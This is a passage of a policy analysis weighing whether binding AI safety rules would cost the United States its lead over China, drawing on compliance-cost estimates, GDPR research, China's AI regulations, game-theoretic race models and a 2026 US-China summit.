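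Supporters of the sales argued that selling China good American chips would keep it dependent on them and leave Huawei with fewer customers. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. Some officials feared that Huawei was becoming a real competitor, which would make export controls less effective. CFR found instead that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia.

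Beijing's response gives some support to the argument for selling chips to China. China restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though its companies wanted more computing power. In November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The approvals have therefore narrowed the gap much less than their size suggests, but mainly because China restricted the imports, since the US administration had been willing to risk narrowing it further.

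It then tightened its policy in one respect, barring advanced American chips on November 16 from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. These decisions are consistent with believing that the lead matters, but not with believing that it outweighs every commercial and diplomatic interest. Officials weighed chip sales case by case, which the slogan "every month counts" would not allow for AI regulation.

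Estimates of how far tighter controls could extend the US lead are forecasts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, projects that cutting off smuggled chips, rented chips and copied outputs together could extend the lead to nine months, from between three and six. The Institute for Progress, in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026), argues that the government could use its existing powers to double the lead by the end of 2027. If that is right, a three-month lead would become six months, and American developers could spend three months on safety and still be as far ahead as they are now.

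## How much do binding rules slow AI developers?

A rule can delay the release of a finished model or the development of the next one. A developer waiting for permission to release a model loses sales and customer feedback, but it can keep training a successor and use the finished model in its own research. If a rule stops training, or takes away the staff and money that training needs, it delays later models too.

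Release dates matter most if the concern is that Chinese companies will win customers. Military power depends instead on the best model the armed forces can use, and a government could start using a model before the public does.

### How a rule costs time

Paperwork takes staff time but seldom delays a model's release. Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the required items. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists further duties for large developers, including a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally and an ownership statement every two years. A large developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a current ownership statement can face a fine of $1,000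 a day, which is too small to give it much reason to postpone a release.

Testing can take longer, especially if the law requires a developer to finish it before release and the testers need the final version of the model. But developers already do a lot of testing, and a rule adds little delay where it requires something a company already does. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared the safety measures in a draft European code with the published practices of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and collected passages relevant to each measure. It did not judge whether the companies would comply.

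If a developer needs approval, the delay depends mostly on the regulator. Abiri reports that Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited about six months for a Chinese security assessment, but most leading Chinese models later cleared it within weeks. He also uses American drug approval as an example of regulation becoming faster. The median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months before Congress reformed the process in 1992 to about 9.9 months in recent years. Even 9.9 months is longer than David Sacks's estimate of the whole American lead, so Sacks's objection to an "FDA for AI" would be reasonable if the agency worked at that speed.

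A limit on training delays development directly, but none of the three state laws on frontier AI contains one. Delays from liability are less predictable because no official tells the developer to wait. The developer's lawyers may hold back a model until they are confident the company could defend its precautions in court. Differing state requirements cause delay only when one process cannot satisfy them all, as it could not if one state required a developer to delete data that another required it to keep. The three frontier laws are similar enough to avoid this problem.

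### What compliance costs

To carry out Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule for frontier developers. They would have reported every quarter and answered any follow-up questions within 30 days. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across no more than 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time.

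Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the estimate was much too low. Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers, and they estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for the first year. This is weak evidence, as he admits, but official estimates are unreliable too. Even 1,140 hours is only about seven months of one person's work.

Official figures are less helpful for the state laws. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, and New York will not enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027. California did estimate the cost of new privacy rules on automated decisions, which apply to many more businesses. Rinehart reports a first-year cost of about $835 million, from an analysis that considered up to 52,326 businesses. A rule can therefore cost the economy a lot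 without costing any frontier developer much.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a detailed estimate of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs, but it based its estimate on the most demanding draft then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in computing. It added the cost of an outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment. For the smallest models it considered, compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment.

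These percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of chips that developers can reuse for later models. It estimated that complying would cost about €1 million for GPT-4, which is 0.22% of the total investment and still only about 2.4% of the estimated staff costs.

Lawmakers who consider only what a rule costs could miss a serious delay. By the same assumptions, the extra evaluation of a 10²⁶ model would take more than five months. If the developer had to do all of it between the end of training and release, a rule that cost less than a tenth of a percent could use up the American lead in released models. The delay could be shorter, because The Future Society was estimating staff effort, and a team can do much of this work while a model is still training.

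A much higher estimate of the cost of complying with the AI Act is 17% of the cost of an AI system, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites the same figure, along with a maximum of €400,000 for some systems. If both figures describe the same kind of system, that system costs about €2.4 million to build, roughly half a percent of The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so we can infer little about a frontier model from the 17% figure.

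European officials have since tried to reduce these burdens. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that changes to digital rules in general could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The package's AI Act relief for small and mid-sized companies would save at least €225 million a year, according to Eunews (2025).

### Alexander and Krishnan on hidden costs

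The writer Scott Alexander takes the danger of hostile superintelligence seriously and wants the United States to stay ahead of China. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most about a thousandth of the total.

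Alexander then asked people who worked at AI companies whether this was realistic. They said most of the burden would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs instead. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, the rules he expected safety campaigners to ask for next. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterward.

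The percentage depends on his high estimate of training costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. If a model cost $1 billion, $25 million of testing would add 2.5%, not counting any delay. But the same testing team can work on every model a company releases in a year, and the final training run is only part of the company's research spending.

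Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that a company can't keep safety work separate from everything else it does. For example, Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thought it slows the business by far more than that, even if it prevents enough trouble to be worth having. He also expected legal uncertainty to make companies cautious, and doubted that the talented young researchers they want to hire would welcome more compliance work.

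Krishnan's argument implies that a test takes longer once the law requires it. An engineer running a voluntary test can decide that the result is clear enough and move on. If a false or incomplete report could lead to a penalty, lawyers will want to read the report and managers will want to approve it, and the engineers may have to wait for both.

This is probably true, but Krishnan does not measure the slowdown at Facebook or anywhere else. He also doesn't discuss the tenfold allowance Alexander had already made for complexity and delay. That allowance rests on informal conversations, so neither has good evidence for the size of the hidden burden. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and American developers released several leading models that year. This makes a drastic slowdown unlikely, but a delay of a week or two would be impossible to detect, because nobody knows when the models would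 have come out without the law.

Alexander and Krishnan disagree less about rules for people who use AI. Alexander thought Colorado's 2024 discrimination law could discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from adopting AI at all, and that China hoped to win by putting AI to use faster. Krishnan also worried about legal obstacles to deployment. A government that accepted the race argument would therefore have more reason to worry about rules like Colorado's than about audits of a few large developers.

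### What other regulation did to innovation

Economists have measured how regulation affects innovation in other industries, including effects beyond the direct cost of compliance. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French companies with around 50 employees, the size at which French law requires a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The share of companies that innovated fell sharply just below the threshold. Companies just below it also responded less when demand for their exports rose, apparently because they did not want to cross it.

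In a model of the whole economy, the rules had an estimated effect equal to a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, which lowered annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only incremental patents declined. Companies that were going to cross the threshold at which the rules applied anyway had a reason to attempt a major innovation.

A frontier developer can hardly compete with OpenAI while keeping its revenue below $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties. The French result is therefore more relevant to a challenger deciding whether to grow. The finding about radical patents is also less reassuring than it sounds, because much of the progress in AI may come from many small improvements.

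The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had larger effects when it began to apply in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell by nearly as much, so the losses included apps that people would have used. GDPR applies worldwide to anyone who handles Europeans' data, so there were few unaffected apps for comparison. But in a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

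Jia, Jin and Wagman compared European and American start-ups and found that GDPR also reduced monthly venture deals in the EU by 26.1%, and early-stage deals by 34%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). They suggested that some investors held back because they could not tell what regulators would accept as compliance. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors had withdrawn from European ventures and that investors generally had turned to companies closer to home.

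Findings on GDPR are the best evidence that digital rules slow innovation, but they mostly concern small companies. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that GDPR had relatively little effect on large technology companies, while small ones lost almost twice as much profit as the average company in the study. Koski and Valmari's *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* also found that small and medium-sized companies that relied heavily on data did worst. GDPR also restricted how app developers earned money from personal data, whereas the state laws on frontier AI do not restrict what a developer can sell. The GDPR evidence suggests that a broad AI law could hurt start-ups badly, but it gives little reason to expect that audits would slow Google.

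Research on environmental rules has been more favorable to regulation. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that a well-designed rule can lead companies to innovate in ways that recover part of the cost of complying, all of it, or more. Abiri relies on this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, and gives the example of California's mandate for zero-emission cars, which he credits with starting the electric vehicle revolution. He also cites Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who reviewed the research and concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

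But Dechezleprêtre and Sato support only part of the Porter hypothesis. They found short-term losses in polluting and energy-intensive industries, and the benefits of the new technology did not appear to cover the costs to the regulated companies. The innovation was also in the area the rules covered. Similar rules for AI might produce better ways to test models or protect their weights, but it is much less clear that they would produce more capable models.

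The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that choosing between digital regulation and innovation is a "false choice". According to Abiri's summary of her work, Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation explains Europe's whole position, but these problems existed before GDPR, so they do not explain why deals and new apps fell after it took effect in May 2018. Bradford accepts that digital rules can impose real costs, especially on smaller companies. If her argument also holds for American AI, capital and immigration policy could affect the lead more than a reporting law would.

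### Three rules and a three-month lead

Suppose the best American developer is three months, or 91 days, ahead of the best Chinese one, and US rules don't slow China down. To compare a higher cost with a delay, we need to know how quickly developers increase their spending. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020.

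If a rule raises costs by a fraction x and spending grows by a factor of g each year, a developer with a fixed budget falls behind by log(1 + x) / log(g) years. A 1% increase in costs puts the developer three or four days behind, or two or three days under Alexander's assumption that ten times the computing power is worth one to two years.

| Rule | Time lost by US developers | Lead in released models | Lead in development |
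|---|---|---|---|
| 1% increase in costs | 3 to 4 days | 87 to 88 days | 87 to 88 days |
| 30-day review before release | 30 days, releases only | 61 days | 91 days |
| Six-month halt in training | About 182 days | China eventually ahead by 91 days | China ahead by 91 days |

A 1% increase in costs could not plausibly change who is ahead. Alexander considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and a 10% increase would delay a developer by four to six weeks. A developer would lose the whole three months only if its costs rose by about 24% to 37%. All these figures assume that the developer cannot spend more, since one that met a 1% increase in costs by raising its budget 1% would lose no time.

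The 30-day review shortens the public lead by a third. Each model comes out 30 days later than it would have, but the delays do not accumulate from one model to the next. Chinese developers who learn from released American models would also have to wait longer for them, so the public lead might shrink by less than 30 days.

The result is worse if the developer needs revenue from one model to fund the next, or if the regulator builds up a backlog. A three-month review would eliminate the American lead in public models. A review as long as a drug review would leave the public American model about seven months behind, although the developer might still have a better model that it hasn't released.

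Only the six-month halt puts China ahead in development, and that depends on how much Chinese developers slow down during it. If they lose half a month for every month of American delay, as assumed earlier, they lose three months and the two countries end up level. American researchers could also keep working on designs and small experiments, so six months without large training runs might set them back less than six months. After the halt, American developers would still have more chips, which Parrack estimates make their research about 1.9 times as fast as China's. At that rate, if China had pulled ahead, they would need a little over three months to catch up and about as long again to restore their lead. But if AI was already speeding up AI research when the halt began, the halt could set them back much further.

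Unlike a general halt, a suspension under the FRONTIER bill would apply to one company's model, so other American developers could continue. The United States would lose its lead only if that company was the sole American developer ahead of China, or if the government suspended several companies' models at once.

### Can rules speed developers up?

Abiri argues that good regulation can help companies move faster. He cites the "sandbox" that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created so that companies could try out new financial products under supervision. Participants received authorization 40% faster than companies in the regulator's usual process, and their funding rose by 15%. But the 40% figure compares two forms of regulation, because British financial companies need authorization either way. American AI developers generally don't need it to release a model. A sandbox could speed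 up an approval system, but this evidence doesn't show that it would be faster than having no approval system.

The rise in funding is more relevant because it suggests that supervision can reassure investors, though the rise may also reflect which companies took part. Abiri's other evidence is weaker. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from more than halved the time it needed to clear data, but a company can adopt such standards without a law. In one survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main source of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

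A developer that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice is presumed to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have more legal certainty and less administrative work than companies that prove compliance another way. This helps developers, but mostly by reducing work that the AI Act created.

Liability is a more promising example, because developers face it even if legislators do nothing. Courts can hold a company responsible for harm under ordinary law, and a hospital that wants to use a model may not know whether it or the developer would have to pay for a mistake. A clear rule could make the hospital more willing to buy, and the revenue could help fund the developer's next model. The GDPR research gives this some indirect support, since investors seem to have been worried in part by uncertainty about enforcement. But the existing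 frontier laws do little to clarify who is liable. The RAISE Act, for example, gives injured people no right to sue under it and leaves other liability questions to the courts.

Rules might also protect the lead by making models harder to steal. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stealing them. The requirement to describe security also doesn't oblige developers to improve it, so the benefit is probably small unless legislators require better security.

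Finally, Alexander argues that light rules now could prevent much heavier ones later. Governments tend to overreact after a disaster, as he thinks they did with aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If safety rules halved the chance of a disaster and added 1% to training costs, he thinks they would probably be worth it even for someone who cared mainly about the race.

The government's ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 gives this argument some support. Bullock points out that officials used export control powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. The ban restricted access to a finished model, not the training of its successor, but a law with a set procedure and a deadline might have resolved the problem sooner. Krishnan worries that regulatory powers tend to expand once they exist, as he says they did in finance after 2008, and officials might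 use their powers more often if they had such a procedure.

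## Does China regulate its developers, and would it match American restraint?

China had binding national rules on AI before any American state passed a law on frontier models. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to pass a government security assessment first, which is more than California, New York or Illinois requires. The third premise is therefore false if it means that Beijing does not regulate its developers. But the Chinese rules mostly control the content that models produce and do little to slow the training of better ones. Washington has not yet offered a deal that would test whether Beijing would limit training if the United States did the same.

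### What the Chinese rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces most of the rules. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilize people have had to file details with the regulator within ten working days of launching a service. The filing covers the algorithm's type, its purpose, and the company's assessment of its risks. As under the Biden order, a company doesn't have to wait for a response from the government.

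The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, are stricter. A public service that could influence opinion needs a security assessment as well as a filing, and in practice regulators expect the assessment before launch. A technical standard from early 2024 shows what they look for. Developers prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with political ones such as inciting subversion and damaging national unity. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

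The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model, use it in its own research and sell access to it abroad without an assessment.

Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Providers must give AI-generated text, images, audio and video a label that people can see or hear, and add a hidden one to the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for these labels. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised penalties and mentioned AI risk monitoring for the first time. The government had planned a comprehensive AI law but dropped it from its legislative agenda in 2025. A national framework on AI safety discusses loss of control and help with making weapons, the risks American frontier laws address, but it is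 not binding.

China's regulator enforces content rules strictly. In a campaign that began in April 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products within about two months. It seems more accommodating toward the leading developers. Baidu first waited six months for its assessment, but the leading developers' assessments soon took weeks. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

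In the formula L − d + c, the Chinese rules therefore add perhaps a few weeks to c for products released in China, and almost nothing for developing new models. They would partly offset a 30-day American review before release, but would not offset an American limit on training.

### Catching up under regulation

Chinese models improved quickly under these rules. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers. The 2023 measures were in force throughout. By late 2026 the gap on general tests was a few months. If a compulsory assessment before launch did not stop Chinese developers from catching up, publishing a safety framework seems unlikely to ruin American ones.

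This comparison is weaker than it looks because the rules did not restrict training. It is also poor evidence of how much testing for dangerous capabilities would burden developers, since that can take much longer than checking that a chatbot refuses political questions. Chinese developers were using methods that American companies had already found, and a rule might do more harm to a developer that has to discover the next method itself. Nobody knows how close the Chinese models would have come to American ones without the rules. The record does refute the claim that any binding rule makes a country uncompetitive, but few careful proponents of the race argument would make that claim.

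Abiri also finds that Beijing faces pressure against regulation, comparable but not identical to the pressure in the US. The draft 2023 measures would have required every generative AI service to have a license and every provider to guarantee that its output was true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet. The final version dropped both requirements but kept the algorithm filings, the security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Reuters judged the final version far less onerous and saw it as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry.

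Abiri links this to Chinese leaders' talk of a contest between major powers. But he acknowledges that Beijing's deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and successive drafts. Regulators might have removed an impossible accuracy requirement even without American competition. Still, the changes suggest that Beijing would resist a rule that seriously slowed its developers, at least if it had to adopt the rule alone.

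### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to build superhuman AI and turn it into lasting dominance over other countries. He concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, agree that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, which would be a strange policy if the government expected those models to decide a war.

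Chinese leaders have nevertheless said for years that they want to lead in AI. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the *People's Daily* as a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. Alibaba's chief executive has made artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human tasks, the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

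Both accounts can be true. China clearly wants the best AI industry in the world, but there is much less evidence of a state program to reach superintelligence first. China's state news agency reported in its headline on Xi's 2025 remarks to the Politburo that he wanted AI work to be "strongly oriented toward applications", which sounds more like industrial policy than a plan for a decisive weapon. One company's stated goal doesn't change that, though a government can quickly adopt such a goal if it starts to look achievable.

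Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument weakens the third premise less than the fourth. A country competing for customers and growth still has reasons not to copy a costly American rule. But if Beijing is not seeking a decisive advantage, the United States has less to lose from a smaller lead. He does not rule out such an advantage, and Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that the leading developer could at some point extend its lead indefinitely.

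### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel threatened. The second country responds, and both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a conflict. Rendall and colleagues think AI is especially likely to cause one. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles and aircraft, and current tests of those capabilities are imprecise. Each side may therefore assume the other is further ahead than it really is.

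Talk of a race can push China to race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. A Chinese official who read that recommendation, and then the later US Action Plan called *Winning the Race*, could reasonably conclude that China needed a similar program. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. In that case, people who make the race argument would have helped make its third premise true.

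This is plausible, but the timing doesn't support the strongest version of it, because China's 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 speech came well before the Trump administration's campaign against AI rules. American export controls on chips, which began in 2022, probably alarmed Beijing more than any speech did, since they were designed to hold China back. This is a drawback of raising c by force. The controls may lengthen the American lead, but they also give Beijing a reason to doubt that Washington wants mutual restraint.

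### Two games with different advice

Game theory shows why people who agree that a race is dangerous can disagree about what to do. Suppose each government either restrains its developers or lets them race, and rates the result from 0 to 4. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the American payoff first, then the Chinese payoff.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
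| Only the US restrains | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Only China restrains | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. If China restrains its developers, racing scores 4 instead of 3, and if China races, it scores 1 instead of 0. China is in the same position, so both race and get 1, when mutual restraint would have given each of them 3. Promising restraint doesn't change this unless the other side can detect and punish a breach. With these numbers, a penalty of more than one point would be enough to deter one.

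The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though each can catch a hare alone. The only change from the first game is that racing against a restrained rival earns 2 instead of 4. Each government now does best by doing what the other does. If the United States thinks China will restrain its developers with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p is above one half. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs, but for any stag hunt payoffs, talks, inspections and visible first steps can help, because each government only needs to be confident enough that the other will restrain its developers.

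If the United States visibly restrains its developers first, China's best reply in a stag hunt is to do the same, and both countries get a payoff of 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, China's best reply is to race, and the United States gets 0. The third premise presupposes that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Which game applies depends on how good it would be to win alone. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first country to build superintelligence will be able to control it and easily disable its rivals' defenses. Winning alone then has a payoff of 4. Under what they call the "extinction doctrine", people will lose control of such a system whoever builds it. If a rushed victory is likely to end that way, it is worth less than mutual restraint, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. However, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues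 quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that even officials who know the danger might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

If an audit delays American developers by three days and makes a disaster less likely, the United States gains from it whether or not China does the same, so neither game describes such a rule. The third premise matters only for rules that delay developers enough to change the race.

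### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

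Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower must cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race.

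If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Raising the lead to 0.5 or lowering enmity to 0.2 would let the leader take every precaution and still win. The model therefore supports Dario Amodei's view that a longer lead can give a developer time for safety work, but it equally supports reducing hostility.

Now suppose a government requires a safety level of at least 0.6, which is more than the American leader can afford.

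| Who must meet the minimum | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | United States | 60% |
| American developers only | China | About 60% |
| Both countries' developers | United States | 40% |

The race argument is most persuasive in this case. If only the US has the rule, the Chinese developer wins by taking about as much risk as the American one would have taken without it, so nobody is safer. A common minimum, however, is better for both countries than no rule. The American payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and China's rises from 0.2 to 0.3 even though it still loses. But China could get 0.4 by secretly breaking the agreement, so both sides would need a way to check compliance. Banking regulators faced a similar problem when they negotiated the Basel accord, a common minimum for bank capital.

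In the paper's model, extra teams, greater enmity and more information about capabilities can also increase the danger. In one example, two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity of 0.5. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both take full precautions. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the average risk of disaster is about 42%, because a team that is slightly behind can see how small a cut in safety would put it in front. Frequent comparisons of American and Chinese models could increase the danger in the same way.

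The model assumes that the race has one finish line, that teams cannot make agreements and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. The last assumption is badly wrong for a reporting duty. The model also leaves out the possibility of making safety measures slow development less. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share safety methods, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

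### The September 2026 summit

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, less than two weeks after the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slowdown. Just before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

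The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence.

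Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the US and Chinese governments did not explain which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

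The US and China announced no limits on training, no shared safety standard and no inspections. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The Associated Press said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, in a report ABC News carried as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

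In his opening remarks, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They repeated these positions in Shenzhen on November 19, when Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI and Xi asked for coordination against AI's security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

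Xi's statements are weak evidence that China would match American limits. They commit him to nothing specific, and a country that is behind might welcome a rule that slowed the country ahead. Abiri adds that Beijing, in its proposals for global governance, warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. But the claim that China would not match American limits is just as uncertain, because Trump rejected global rules without finding out what Beijing would accept in return.

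Bessent's plans for the dialogue suggest a modest way to find out whether China would match American restraint. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. China already requires an assessment at that stage, so it could add questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks without creating a new system. American testers could download Chinese open-weight models and check the results themselves. They could not verify a limit on training this way, because they would need access to Chinese data centers or reliable information about how developers were using their chips.

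## Does national security call for leaving developers alone or for controlling them?

If China would not match an American limit, a rule that shortens the US lead has to provide enough security to make up for the loss. The fourth premise is that it cannot, because the lead protects the country more than the rule would. Suppose losing one month of the lead does a hundredth as much damage to national security as a major attack carried out with AI. A rule that shortens the lead by a month is then worth having if it makes such an attack more than one percentage point less likely. If the rule shortens the lead by only three days, the threshold falls to a tenth of a point.

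Nobody has reliable figures for how much either leaving developers alone or controlling them helps national security, but the Trump administration had to weigh the two repeatedly in 2026. In May, Trump dropped a voluntary testing plan, saying he wanted to protect the US lead over China. In June, his Commerce Department issued an order that took a leading American model off the market.

### What leaving developers alone may cost

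The first risk is theft by foreign states, and Parrack doubts that American developers are on track to stop it. After a theft, the developer still has its own copy and most of its customers, but the country has lost an advantage over a rival. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the country would want.

The second risk is that AI models will help attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. That ability is as useful to a criminal who wants to shut down a hospital as it is to the hospital's security staff. Help with biological weapons could be worse, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than repairing software.

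Unreliable military systems pose a different kind of danger, because they can do harm even if no enemy misuses them. A system that misidentifies a target could kill friendly troops, and one that wrongly reports an attack could start a fight that neither government wanted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. But adopting a system early does not make an army stronger if the system fails in conditions that nobody tested. Armed forces also buy commercial models, so they inherit whatever faults the developer missed.

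The usual reply is that falling behind leaves a country facing the same dangers with weaker defenses. American rules do not stop Chinese developers, who are only months behind in this field, from building models that can attack computer networks. When the Chinese developers catch up, American hospitals and banks will be safer if they have already used a better model to find and repair the flaws in their systems.

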